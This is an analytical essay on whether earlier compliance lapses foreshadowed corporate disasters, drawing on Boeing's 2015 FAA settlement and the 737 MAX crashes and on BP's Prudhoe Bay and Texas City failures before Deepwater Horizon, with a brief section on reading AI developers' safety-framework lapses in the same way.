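# Did small safety lapses foreshadow corporate disasters, and can such histories be read across to AI developers?

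## What does it mean to say that a small lapse foreshadowed a disaster?

In December 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to settle thirteen enforcement cases. Most of them involved "apparent failures of corrective action", according to the FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2015), meaning that Boeing had promised to fix a problem that then persisted or came back. Two of its new 737 MAX airliners later crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed the crashes on faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency among its managers and very weak oversight by the FAA.

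People often conclude from such a pair of events that the small failure showed what the company was like, and that somebody should have seen the large one coming. The histories of BP, Pacific Gas and Electric, Purdue Pharma, Volkswagen and Facebook can be told the same way, since each had a penalty or a broken rule on file years before a much larger failure. That conclusion may be right, but to judge it, one has to ask what someone reading the settlement in December 2015, before the crashes, could have learned from it about Boeing's later conduct.

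Boeing's five-year agreement with the FAA exposed it to up to $24 million in further penalties if it missed its commitments, so FAA officials plainly thought that it might. In February 2021 the FAA (2021) assessed $5.4 million of that sum because Boeing had missed some of its improvement targets and some managers had not given compliance enough priority. Boeing's record of unkept promises to fix things was decent evidence that it would break more such promises. It was much weaker evidence that Boeing would mislead the regulator about a new airliner, and weaker still that the airliner would crash. Most of the disagreement about foreshadowing is over how much weaker the evidence is for these later events.

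A *lapse* is a documented breach of a rule, standard or promise that seemed minor, or cheap to correct, when someone found it. A *costly decision* is one in which the safe option would have meant giving up a lot of money, time or market position. The *foreshadowing claim* is that a firm's earlier lapses were evidence, available at the time, of how it would act in a costly decision.

The words "available at the time" rule out a memo that investigators find in a company's files only after a disaster. Such a memo may explain a great deal, but no outsider could have used it beforehand. The relevant time is when the decision was made, which can be years before the disaster, so a lapse that came to light after a decision cannot have foreshadowed it. The 737 MAX entered commercial service in 2017, so Boeing's engineers and managers had probably decided much of its design by the time the company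 signed the settlement.

### Three versions of the claim

"Foreshadowed" is vague. One thing it can mean is that the lapse helped cause the later failure. *Boeing has a long history of failing to fix safety problems* (Laris), a Washington Post report written after the MAX crashes, describes an older case that fits this meaning well. In 1987 a cargo door opened on a Pan Am 747. Two years later a cargo door broke off a United Airlines 747 near Honolulu, and the decompression threw nine passengers to their deaths. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that the lack of timely corrective action by Boeing and the FAA after the 1987 incident contributed to the 1989 accident.

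In the common-cause version, an underlying problem, such as managers who rank deadlines above compliance, produces both the lapse and the later failure. The lapse itself need not do any harm. Correcting it will not prevent the disaster, because the cause is still there, but noticing it is useful because it is a symptom of that cause. FAA officials took this kind of view of Boeing's lapses before either crash. One of them told Laris that the agency had bundled its cases into a single deal because it was trying to deal with "broader systemic issues anyway". Neither crash had happened by 2015, however, so this was a claim only about what connected the lapses to one another.

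The remaining possibility is that the lapse came before the failure but was otherwise unrelated to it. Large manufacturers under constant inspection will always have some lapse on file. Boeing and the FAA stated in their 2015 agreement that even well-designed compliance processes are "subject to human error". If any large firm's record would contain a lapse, finding one in Boeing's means little.

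The fact that a lapse came before a disaster does not support the claim that it foreshadowed the disaster. A common cause supports the claim if the lapse was a fairly specific symptom of that cause, one that healthier firms show less often. If the lapse helped cause the disaster, that supports the claim only if people at the time could have traced how one would lead to the other, as they could with the cargo doors. A causal link that nobody could have traced until after the accident explains the accident but would not have warned anyone.

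Most disasters at large companies probably had lapses before them, since investigators who go back through a firm's files after a disaster nearly always find something. People confuse this with the claim that most lapses are followed by disasters, which is almost certainly false, just as most kitchen fires start with cooking but hardly any cooking starts a fire.

Lapses can make a disaster much more likely even if the disaster remains improbable. Investigators trace a disaster back to earlier lapses, but a regulator, investor or employee with a new penalty notice has to judge what may follow. A list of disasters preceded by lapses is little help to them without a count of the lapses that led to nothing. Laris quotes Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, on the safety record of American commercial flying, which was one death in ten years, over 90 million flights. During that decade,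 the FAA opened the cases it later settled with Boeing. Elwell had an interest in stressing the figure, and it excludes the MAX crashes, which happened abroad. Still, FAA inspectors were finding lapses throughout a period in which almost nobody died on an American airliner.

### Four tests

Four questions can be put to any history of this kind:

1. How small was the lapse in truth?
2. Did it share the later failure's hazard, and the part of the firm where the failure arose?
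3. Do documents show cost or schedule pressure in the later decision?
4. Did anyone write down the link before the disaster?

The size of the earlier lapse matters because the foreshadowing claim is interesting only if something minor revealed something major. If the earlier event was already a grave failure, the history shows only that a firm with one grave failure went on to have another. Whether a lapse counts as small also depends on what it is compared with. Boeing's $12 million settlement was small next to the profits it made after signing, which had passed $20 billion by the end of September 2018, according to Laris. But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Boeing to pay $12M to settle U.S. jet safety cases* (2015) describes the same sum as the second-highest penalty in any enforcement case that the FAA had settled.

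The judgement of the people who found the lapse is probably a better guide to its danger than the fine, because fines are negotiated. The FAA stated in its agreement with Boeing that it would not have accepted the sums without the company's promises of reform. World Airline News' *Boeing’s statement on U.S. Federal Aviation Administration settlement* (2015) reproduces the agency's announcement. Two of the thirteen cases were already under way, one over late technical information on fuel tanks and the other over misshapen fasteners from a supplier, and the FAA did not allege that these had made any aircraft unsafe.

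American sentencing law has a rule much like the second test, shared hazard. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), a judge setting a convicted organisation's fine starts from a culpability score of five points and may add one or two for prior history. Only similar misconduct counts, and it must have led to a criminal adjudication, or to civil or administrative adjudications covering at least two separate instances, within the ten years before the new offence (five years for the two-point addition). If a company has separately managed lines of business with their own books, the judge looks only at the record of the line that committed the new offence. The rule is meant to measure blame, so it does not prove that similar and recent misconduct is the best predictor, but the intuition behind it is sensible.

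Whether two failures seem similar depends on how they are described. Late paperwork about fuel tanks and a badly designed anti-stall system have almost nothing in common as engineering, but they look alike if both are described as failures to give the regulator what it needed. Any two failures match if the description is loose enough. The fair procedure is to choose a description using only the earlier record, and then look at the later failure.

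The claim concerns choices in which safety was expensive, so it requires evidence of cost pressure. If a firm's engineers did not know of a danger, there was no such choice for the lapse to foreshadow, whatever the lapse may have revealed about their competence. The evidence has to come from the later decision itself, in budgets, schedules, emails or testimony. A profit motive is not enough, since the companies that chose safety also wanted profits. The MAX case offers possible evidence, as Security Management's *U.S. House Committee Releases Report on Boeing's 737 MAX* lists production pressures first among the five themes of the House staff's findings.

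The most direct proof that people could read the evidence at the time is a dated document, written before the disaster, in which a regulator, auditor, employee or reporter connected the lapse with the danger. Anything written afterwards is suspect, because knowing the outcome changes how people judge the signs. Laris called the 2015 settlement "largely overlooked" until the first crash gave it new urgency. Even after the second crash, an FAA official told him that it was too early to connect the settlement's concerns with what investigators were looking into. The lack of an earlier warning does not refute a foreshadowing claim, since perhaps nobody looked, and a warning does not prove one, because people also issue warnings about firms that never have a disaster.

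A history can pass all four tests and still come from a set of cases chosen because they ended in disaster. The tests are therefore more useful for weakening a claim about one firm than for establishing a rule about firms in general.

### The legal instruments in these histories

Lapses usually become public through some legal settlement or sentence, and a handful of these recur.

The FAA settled the thirteen enforcement cases against Boeing without a contest and gave up its claim to civil penalties. In return, Boeing paid money and accepted five years of audits, annual reports and targets for the quality and punctuality of its submissions. If the FAA was dissatisfied, it had to tell Boeing in writing, and Boeing had twenty business days to reply and could propose a fix. After that, the FAA could charge Boeing part of the deferred $24 million, up to half of it for each half of the term, and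 Boeing could not appeal. Laris reported that the FAA chose not to use this power in 2018. Most of Boeing's percentage targets are blank in the public copy of the agreement, so outsiders cannot work out how far short it fell.

A consent order is also a binding settlement with a regulator. It sets future duties and penalties for breaching them, so a company that repeats the conduct faces a charge of violating the order in addition to any other charges.

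In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge against a company and later drop it if the company has kept the conditions it accepted. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* describes such agreements as a "middle ground" between declining to prosecute and obtaining a conviction. *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a hostile account by the advocacy group Public Citizen, gives the usual term as two or three years, sometimes under a monitor whom the department has approved. Boeing entered into one over the 737 MAX in January 2021. The company admitted misleading regulators about the aircraft's safety and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, but did not plead guilty, according to Michigan Public's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 Billion Settlement Over Deadly 737 Max Crashes* (2021).

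It is hard to tell whether these agreements reform companies. *Corporate Crime* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 152 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements and found that the Justice Department had no measures of how they contributed to fighting corporate crime. GAO suggested using successful completion as a stand-in for reform, and the department later began to report each year how many agreements had ended successfully. This measure is imperfect, since a company might meet every condition and change rather little.

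Corporate integrity agreements come from health care. A company, often one settling allegations of fraud against federal health programmes, accepts duties that last five years. These can include hiring a compliance officer, paying an independent organisation for reviews and filing annual reports. In exchange, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) agrees not to seek the company's exclusion from Medicare, Medicaid and the other federal health programmes (HHS Office of Inspector General, *Corporate Integrity Agreements*). Companies that settle this way typically admit no liability.

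After a company is convicted, a court can put it on probation and supervise it for up to five years, and for at least one if the crime was a felony. Under the guidelines a judge must order probation in several situations, including when the company had a criminal adjudication for similar misconduct within the previous five years and then offended again. The company must commit no further crime, and the judge may add other conditions, such as a compliance programme, regular reports and unannounced examinations of its books. If the company breaks a condition, the judge can lengthen the term, tighten the conditions, or revoke probation and resentence the company. After repeated breaches, the judge may appoint a master or trustee. Probation is common. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Organizations Section*, 84 of the 110 organisations in the figures for fiscal year 2025 received it.

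A firm makes new promises under any of these instruments, so it can lapse again just by missing a report or a target. The instruments also differ greatly as evidence of past conduct. A company on probation has been convicted, one under a deferred prosecution agreement may have admitted the facts without being convicted, and one that settled with a regulator may have admitted nothing. A writer who says that a firm "had a record" could mean any of these.

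### Why people now ask this of AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models make many of their public safety commitments voluntarily. They do this mainly through safety frameworks, published policies in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer largely writes, interprets and revises this policy itself. Small breaches of such commitments are on record, such as over the timing of a safety report. Developers have rarely faced the conditions that would require them to keep the expensive commitments, which are to hold back a finished model or to stop training one while competitors carry on.

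Anyone who wants to know whether a developer would keep a difficult promise therefore has little to go on except how it has treated the easy ones, and the corporate histories seem to offer a way to interpret that record. The comparison is loose in at least one respect. In Boeing's case an outside agency set the standard, found the breach and set a penalty for the next one, whereas a developer that departs from its own policy may face no such agency. It isn't clear whether this makes a developer's lapses more or less revealing. Breaking an easy promise that nobody demanded might be unusually revealing, but staff applying a new, loosely worded policy for the first time will make mistakes at any company, including a careful one. Good behaviour is also ambiguous. A developer that publishes every report on time has shown that it keeps easy promises, which is worth knowing, but a firm that would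 abandon a difficult one might do the same.

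## Did Boeing's earlier compliance lapses foreshadow the 737 MAX decisions?

The thirteen cases that Boeing settled in December 2015 varied greatly in seriousness. One stemmed from the 1996 fuel tank explosion on TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, which killed 230 people. The FAA later required changes to make fuel tanks less flammable, and in 2008 it gave manufacturers more than two years to send airlines the technical information they needed. Boeing missed that deadline by more than 300 days, according to Laris.

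In July 2012 the FAA proposed a penalty of $13.6 million for the delay, which affected 383 American-registered 747s and 757s. A year later it proposed another $2.75 million because Boeing had been slow to deal with misshapen fasteners a supplier had made for the 777. AIN's *Boeing, FAA Reach Settlement on Regulatory Compliance Issues*, a trade-press report from the time of the settlement, gives both figures. The $12 million Boeing paid for all thirteen cases was less than the FAA had first proposed for these two, although the deferred $24 million could have made the total much larger.

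The FAA's statement that it alleged no unsafe condition covered only those two cases, and the other eleven are harder to judge. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) lists tools left inside aircraft, cargo doors wrongly installed on the 777, and subcontractors who falsified certification records. Workers had also wrongly installed the panels that keep a sudden loss of pressure from collapsing the cabin floor.

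The falsified records came from a Japanese supplier, where a mechanic had worked on cargo doors for years without the correct tool and had recorded the work as properly done. Boeing told Laris that its suppliers remeasured all the large 777 doors and found none out of specification. By that account the doors were fine, but inspectors rely on the records to know whether they are. The FAA also found that some of Boeing's own employees had entered false information, including for a 787 that later leaked fuel. Boeing called that an isolated event.

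The settlement also covered the Boeing employees who check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA has too few staff to examine every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the checking to these employees under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. They are supposed to judge a design as the FAA would, but FAA officials had found some of the most senior of them arguing Boeing's side in disputes over compliance, and even travelling to Washington to do it. Boeing promised in the settlement that whoever held the top two posts in the unit "will not advocate" for the company on such questions.

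Boeing said in December 2015 that most of the penalty cases were years old and that it had already made, or was making, many of the improvements.

### What the FAA found later

The FAA found in February 2021 that Boeing had missed some of its targets, which cost the company $5.4 million, a little under a quarter of the deferred sum. On the same day the FAA announced a further $1.21 million penalty for two newer cases in which managers had pressured members of the certification unit or interfered with their work. The FAA's *2021 Signed Interference Settlement Agreement* (2021) shows that, after further reviewing whether the evidence was adequate, the agency dropped an allegation that Boeing had retaliated against a manager in the unit for reporting such pressure. Even without that allegation, the FAA was penalising Boeing over the independence of the same unit whose leaders it had tried to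 restrain in 2015.

Three months later Boeing agreed to pay at least $17 million over defects in how it built the 737. According to the FAA's *Boeing to Pay at Least $17 Million to Settle Enforcement Cases* (2021), Boeing had installed equipment on 759 aircraft, both MAX and older 737s, containing sensors not approved for that equipment. (These were parts of a cockpit display, not the sensors involved in the crashes.) It had also sought certification for about 178 MAX aircraft that may have had nonconforming slat tracks, the rails that guide the movable panels on the front of the wing.

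In 2015 Boeing promised to make much more use of the Boeing Problem Solving Model, its in-house method for finding the root causes of problems. In the May 2021 agreement, the FAA required Boeing to apply the same method to parts that suppliers had shipped before testing was complete or after the parts had failed. Tools and other debris also kept turning up in finished aircraft. The Air Force halted deliveries of a Boeing tanker twice in 2019 because of this debris, and in February 2020 Boeing found debris in the fuel tanks of dozens of undelivered MAX aircraft.

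So the 2015 settlement was a good guide to later problems in Boeing's factories. In January 2024, for example, a door plug came off a 737 MAX in flight after workers had left out its bolts. The problems may seem to have persisted partly because inspectors looked harder after the crashes, but they were real and resembled the old ones. In both MAX crashes, however, the MCAS software responded to a false sensor reading as Boeing's engineers had designed it to, so the crashes did not come from a factory error of this kind.

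### How Boeing arrived at the MAX

Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft to replace the 737. In December 2010 its rival Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing model with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 per cent. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told employees the next month that it was hard to find a compelling business case for putting new engines on the 737.

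In the spring of 2011, the head of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive to say that his airline, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By the end of August, Boeing had launched the re-engined 737, with commitments for 496 aircraft. An outside analyst estimated the cost of updating the 737 at about $3 billion, compared with roughly $10 billion for a new design.

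Updating an old airliner is an ordinary commercial choice, and Boeing had done it with the 737 many times. This update was risky because Boeing wanted pilots of the previous model, the 737 Next Generation, to need little training to fly the MAX, which would save their airlines a lot of money. The FAA grades such training from Level A to Level E. A pilot can complete Level B in a few hours on a tablet, while Level D generally requires time in a full-flight simulator, a machine that costs millions of dollars.

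One of Boeing's stated objectives for the programme was that the FAA would require no pilot training above Level B. In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), the company accepted that, by its own assessment, avoiding simulator training had saved it $243.6 million. It had also promised Southwest Airlines, a large 737 customer, a lower price on each aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training. A Boeing technical pilot wrote in an internal chat in November 2014 that nothing could jeopardise Level B.

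The training target affected the cockpit design early on. Since 1982, new airliners have commonly had a central display that shows the crew which systems have failed and helps them decide which to deal with first. The 737 did not have one, but the latest FAA rule on crew alerts would have required something like it. In June 2012 a Boeing employee gave a presentation on how to get an exception to the rule. The employee said that complying would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and that pilots would need more training. The plan was for Boeing to argue that compliance was impractical, with help from the finance staff on "how to structure our cost story". The FAA granted the exception. House staff cite experts who believe such a display might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

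Boeing originally developed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) for a narrower problem than it later addressed. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher up. This made the nose tend to pitch up in a high-speed wind-up turn, a tight corkscrew that test pilots fly for certification and airline passengers should never experience. Engineers first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem. They then added MCAS, software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The first version could act only in that manoeuvre, at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8.

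Boeing's staff had some warning of what could go wrong with MCAS. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he found the result "catastrophic". House staff say that Boeing never shared this with the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. Engineers also considered a cockpit light to show that MCAS had failed, but dropped the idea. According to notes from a May 2014 meeting, a failure was rated minor if the crew got a warning and major if they did not.

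Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. In an email that the House Transportation Committee obtained, an employee summarising a 2013 meeting warned that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean a "greater certification and training impact".

In June 2015 Boeing employees briefed the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, the office that decides how much training pilots need. They described MCAS as limited to the wind-up turn, which meant that hardly any pilot would ever encounter it. Boeing then expanded MCAS so that it could activate from about Mach 0.2, which covers nearly all the speeds at which the aircraft flies, including those shortly after take-off and around landing.

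MCAS also relied on only one of the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. These sensors measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was much too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), the single-sensor design contradicted both long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the rules.

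### What the FAA was not told

In August 2016 the Aircraft Evaluation Group provisionally settled on Level B training, while its staff still believed that MCAS worked only in the wind-up turn. On 15 November Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX found MCAS acting at low speed during a simulator session. He told a colleague in a chat that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it was not a lie, because no one had told them. The Justice Department's statement of facts does not name the pilot, but House staff identify the holder of that post as Mark Forkner.

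A senior engineer confirmed to Forkner that MCAS could act outside the wind-up turn. A week after the simulator session, Forkner proposed that the FAA omit MCAS from its training report, arguing that it lay outside the normal operating envelope. He repeated the request in January 2017. The FAA published the report that July, requiring no more than Level B training and leaving out MCAS. Airline pilots' manuals also left it out. The training office learned of MCAS's wider operating range only after the first crash.

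Other Boeing employees had told the FAA about the change, but they told the staff who decide whether an aircraft is airworthy. Those staff work in a different part of the agency from the training office. In September 2020 one of Boeing's lawyers wrote to the House committee that employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name and called it new. That is compatible with the statement of facts, according to which the training office knew that MCAS existed but did not know how it had changed.

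### The four tests

Most of Boeing's lapses were small when taken one at a time. Inspectors are there to catch problems like late documents, misshapen fasteners and a missing lock wire (a backup that keeps a bolt from working loose). The false records were worse, and so was Boeing's repeated failure to make promised repairs last. The settlement was a sign of a chronic problem, but nobody reading it would have concluded that a Boeing aircraft was about to crash.

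Boeing's earlier lapses mostly involved different hazards and a different part of the firm from the MAX failures, though all the cases concerned Boeing Commercial Airplanes, the division that built the MAX, and some concerned the 737 programme. The earlier cases were largely about production and late paperwork, while the MAX failed in design and certification. The FAA's penalty policy, as set out in its 2021 agreements with Boeing, considers whether violations involved similar regulations and similar facts. On either measure, a drill bit in a wing differs greatly from a flight-control program with one input.

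Another difference is that the 2015 lapses broke rules, while the FAA allowed several of the MAX decisions, such as the exception on crew alerts. An international panel that the FAA set up after the crashes found that Boeing and the agency had followed the process for changed aircraft, but that the process did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes. A company's record of breaking rules is weak evidence of what it will do where the rules permit too much.

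The certification unit is the one strong link between Boeing's earlier lapses and the MAX. House staff found several cases in which its members raised a problem with the MAX inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, because nothing required them to. The FAA had worried about something similar in 2015. This helps explain how a weak design was approved, but not what Forkner did, because he was not giving the FAA airworthiness findings. His Flight Technical Team dealt with the training office and was separate from the group that dealt with airworthiness.

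The 787's battery problems, which were not in the settlement, are a closer match to the MAX decisions. In January 2013 regulators grounded the new 787 worldwide after two battery incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in November 2014 that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had missed the omission. Boeing's engineers later made a similar mistake with MCAS when they underestimated how a failure would affect the aircraft and crew. House staff write that the 787's problems foreshadowed the MAX's, and the case for this is stronger than for any of the other earlier events. But a problem that grounded the 787 for more than three months was a serious design failure that preceded a worse one, not a small lapse.

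There is plenty of evidence that cost pressure shaped the training target, much of it in the company's own words at the time. In December 2014 Forkner joked in an email that if Boeing lost Level B, people would blame him for costing it "tens of millions of dollars". The evidence is thinner for the two engineering choices that mattered most, widening MCAS and relying on a single sensor. The Justice Department's statement of facts gives no reason for the first and does not discuss the second. House staff argue that treating the MAX as a variant of an old aircraft led its designers to think of MCAS as a minor addition. This is plausible, but it describes a habit of thought more than a decision to save money.

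Boeing did not always choose speed. In May 2017, just before the first delivery, it suspended MAX test flights because an engine supplier might have delivered defective turbine discs, and it sent about 30 engines back for inspection. The pause lasted less than a week, so it did not cost Boeing very much. Still, it is some evidence against the view that the 2015 record revealed Boeing's character.

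Before the crashes, FAA officials had partly connected Boeing's compliance lapses to broader problems at the company. Laris reported that in 2015 the agency wanted to address Boeing's corporate culture and governance, including what officials saw as a lack of transparency. His 2019 account, written after both crashes, relied partly on interviews with unnamed officials, so hindsight may have sharpened their memories. The clause about the top two posts is better evidence because it dates from 2015. It shows that the FAA already doubted the independence of Boeing's designated checkers while they were working on the MAX.

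In a survey inside Boeing in November 2016, 39 per cent of the employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure", which supports the same worry. This often-cited figure has two weaknesses as a warning sign. The survey was internal, so outsiders could not have used it before the crashes. There is also no comparable figure for other manufacturers, because the House committee looked only at Boeing's unit. If a third of such employees say the same at companies whose aircraft do not crash, 39 per cent is not very informative. Nobody seems to have connected either the settlement or the survey with the design of the MAX before October 2018.

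The dates weaken the claim further. By the time of the settlement, Boeing had already launched the MAX, adopted the Level B target, applied for its exceptions and created MCAS, so the settlement cannot have foreshadowed any of that. The two earlier penalty proposals, of 2012 and 2013, were public while some of it was happening. The settlement did come before the concealment of November 2016, and perhaps before the widening of MCAS, which happened at some point between June 2015 and August 2016. Despite the overlap, the same bad habit could still have caused both the compliance lapses and the MAX decisions, but a reader of the settlement would have learned of that habit late.

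At best, then, Boeing's earlier lapses foreshadowed the 737 MAX decisions only in part. In December 2015 an attentive outsider had good reason to doubt that the FAA was getting an independent view of Boeing's designs, and that doubt turned out to be justified. But they had little reason to expect a dangerous flight-control system, and even less to expect that employees would mislead the FAA's training office.

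### One company or two pilots?

The value of the 2015 record as evidence also depends on how widespread the later misconduct was. In its 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training office. The department later agreed to ask the court to dismiss the single charge. It stated in the agreement that the misconduct was not pervasive, did not involve many employees and was not helped by senior management. Its lawyers listed the 2015 settlement in Boeing's history of misconduct but added no points for it when calculating the fine, probably because a settlement is not the kind of adjudication that the sentencing guidelines count. If only two people were responsible, a record of loose tools and late documents elsewhere in the company is poor evidence about them.

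House staff saw a much wider failure of culture than prosecutors did. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the prosecutors described a fraud on one FAA office and the committee described the whole programme. The committee's Democratic staff alone wrote its report.

Prosecutors then charged Forkner with defrauding Boeing's airline customers, and a federal jury in Texas acquitted him in March 2022. The verdict does not show that the statement of facts is wrong, because the charge was different from the one against Boeing, and jurors can believe much of a prosecutor's story and still have a reasonable doubt. But it means that no individual has been convicted for the most clear-cut act of concealment in the MAX case.

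Forkner's acquittal both strengthens and weakens the foreshadowing claim. If he did not set out to deceive anyone, the problem may have been that engineers expanded MCAS without telling the people responsible for describing it to the FAA, and that nobody corrected the record afterwards. That resembles the late and incomplete submissions of 2015 much more than fraud would. But such a failure of communication would also mean that nobody at Boeing had weighed the cost of telling the training office and decided against it, so this part of the story would contain no such decision for the earlier lapses to foreshadow.

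## Did corrosion at Prudhoe Bay and the Texas City explosion foreshadow Deepwater Horizon?

Boeing's 2015 settlement came too late to warn anyone about most of the 737 MAX decisions, but BP's troubles came early enough to serve as a warning. On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well, which BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, blew out and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing eleven men and causing the largest offshore oil spill in American history. When BP leased the site in March 2008, it had already agreed to plead guilty to crimes over a fatal explosion at its Texas City refinery and an oil spill at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, and outside investigators had reported on both.

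### Corrosion at Prudhoe Bay

BP pleaded guilty in 1999 to a felony over illegal dumping in Alaska, so it was supposed to be reforming its business there when the warnings about Prudhoe Bay began. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the company's confidential reviews and published their contents in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. In 2001 a panel of experts hired by BP found "unacceptable" maintenance backlogs. BP had neglected to clean and check emergency shutoff valves and gas and fire detectors.

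In 2004 the law firm Vinson & Elkins, also working for BP, warned that corrosion endangered operations at the field. Workers told the lawyers they felt pressure to skip tests and pipe cleaning to save money. The lawyers also found that BP's demands on its contractors had made people afraid to report problems, and they criticised the "aggressive management style" of the corrosion manager, Richard Woollam. Some workers alleged that colleagues had falsified inspection data, but the lawyers did not investigate enough to say whether this was true.

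In March 2006 more than 200,000 gallons of crude oil leaked onto the tundra through a corroded hole in a pipeline at Prudhoe Bay. It was the largest spill ever on Alaska's North Slope, and the oil may have been leaking for five days before anyone noticed. In August BP found severe corrosion in a second line and announced a shutdown of the field. *BP Alaska North Slope Pipeline Shutdowns* (Parfomak, 2007) reports an initial estimate that this would cut American oil supplies by 2.6 per cent, but BP soon restored most of the production.

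Both pipes were oil transit lines, part of 16 miles of trunk lines that feed the trans-Alaska pipeline. BP's staff thought these lines were practically immune to corrosion, because they carried oil that was supposed to be free of corrosive water and none had failed in 29 years. But production was falling, so the oil moved more slowly and sediment settled in the pipe. According to the article *North Slope pipeline integrity*, bacteria grew in the sediment and produced acids that corroded the steel. More water was also getting into the lines, which made BP's anti-corrosion chemicals much less effective.

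Pipeline companies usually clear sediment by pushing a device called a scraper pig through the pipe, and they use "smart" pigs to check the steel for damage. BP had last cleaned the western line in 1998, according to the News-Miner (2006), an Alaskan newspaper. The head of the federal pipeline regulator told Congress that most companies clean such lines every week or two, but BP disputed this. Federal rules did not yet fully cover low-pressure lines like these, but Alaska's regulators had warned BP in May 2002 that it was failing to maintain its pipelines. They then spent two years trying to get BP to remove sediment that could interfere with leak detection.

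Some of the work was deferred to save money. In a May 2001 email, in the files of the Alaska Legislature, Woollam called these "difficult times" for the Prudhoe Bay budget and asked about a decision affecting two inspection programmes, one for corrosion under insulation and one for buried road crossings. Booz Allen Hamilton, the consultants BP hired to explain the leaks, found that Woollam's team had made trade-offs to meet its budget targets, but that larger budgets alone would not have prevented the leaks (Loy 2007, *Savings undercut pipeline upkeep*).

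The way BP assessed its risks helps explain the second finding. The health and safety programme in Alaska dealt only with workplace safety, so its reviews of possible major accidents never considered corrosion in the transit lines. BP had also split the corrosion team between town and field, and neither half took responsibility for those lines. The team would probably have spent any extra money on the pipes it was already worried about. BP's own figures fit this explanation. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP describes Prudhoe Bay pipeline anticorrosion work* gives the 2006 corrosion budget as $74 million, 80 per cent more than in 2001, and says BP concentrated its efforts where it expected corrosion.

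Booz Allen Hamilton's consultants, who were working for BP, saw no sign that anyone had acted in bad faith. But they were not looking for evidence of negligence, and they did not list Woollam among the 75 people they interviewed. Federal prosecutors blamed the spills on BP's "knowing neglect" of corroding pipes (Loy 2007, *BP fined $20 million for pipeline corrosion*). In November 2007 BP's Alaskan subsidiary pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour under the Clean Water Act, with $20 million in penalties (Petroleum News, *BP pleads guilty to Clean Water violation*).

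The 2004 review was a good warning of the Alaskan spill. It identified the right oilfield and the right hazard two years in advance, although it seems not to have singled out the transit lines. It is fairly clear that lapses in Alaska foreshadowed a disaster in Alaska, but whether they foreshadowed Deepwater Horizon is a separate question.

### Texas City and the two kinds of safety

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The unit that exploded relied on equipment from the 1950s that many other companies had stopped using. In 2002, after several serious releases, BP considered removing the equipment but kept it, partly because of cost pressure and partly because an exemption from federal air rules allowed BP to keep using it.

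*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, describes the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation of the Texas City refinery explosion. The board found that BP had set targets for budget cuts of 25 per cent in 1999 and another 25 per cent in 2005, while much of the refinery was in disrepair. It concluded that organisational and safety deficiencies at every level of BP had caused the explosion.

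The Texas City explosion had its own precursor at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland, which had a power failure, a burst steam pipe and a fire over two weeks in 2000. British safety officials found weaknesses in how BP managed safety there, and BP's chief executive told staff the company would learn from the incidents. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP never systematically reviewed its other refineries to make the changes the officials had recommended.

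At the board's urging, BP commissioned an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) examined all five of BP's American refineries and distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers hazards such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once, including people outside the plant. It depends on sound design, inspection, working alarms and careful review of any change to equipment or procedures.

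Personal safety is easier to measure than process safety, because minor injuries are common enough to count. Explosions are so rare that a badly run refinery can go years without one. BP had emphasised personal safety, and its injury rates had improved considerably. The panel found that BP "mistakenly interpreted" the improvement as a sign that process safety was acceptable. BP's *Sustainability Review 2009*, two years after the panel reported, still cited a fall of about 75 per cent in injury rates and spills since 1999.

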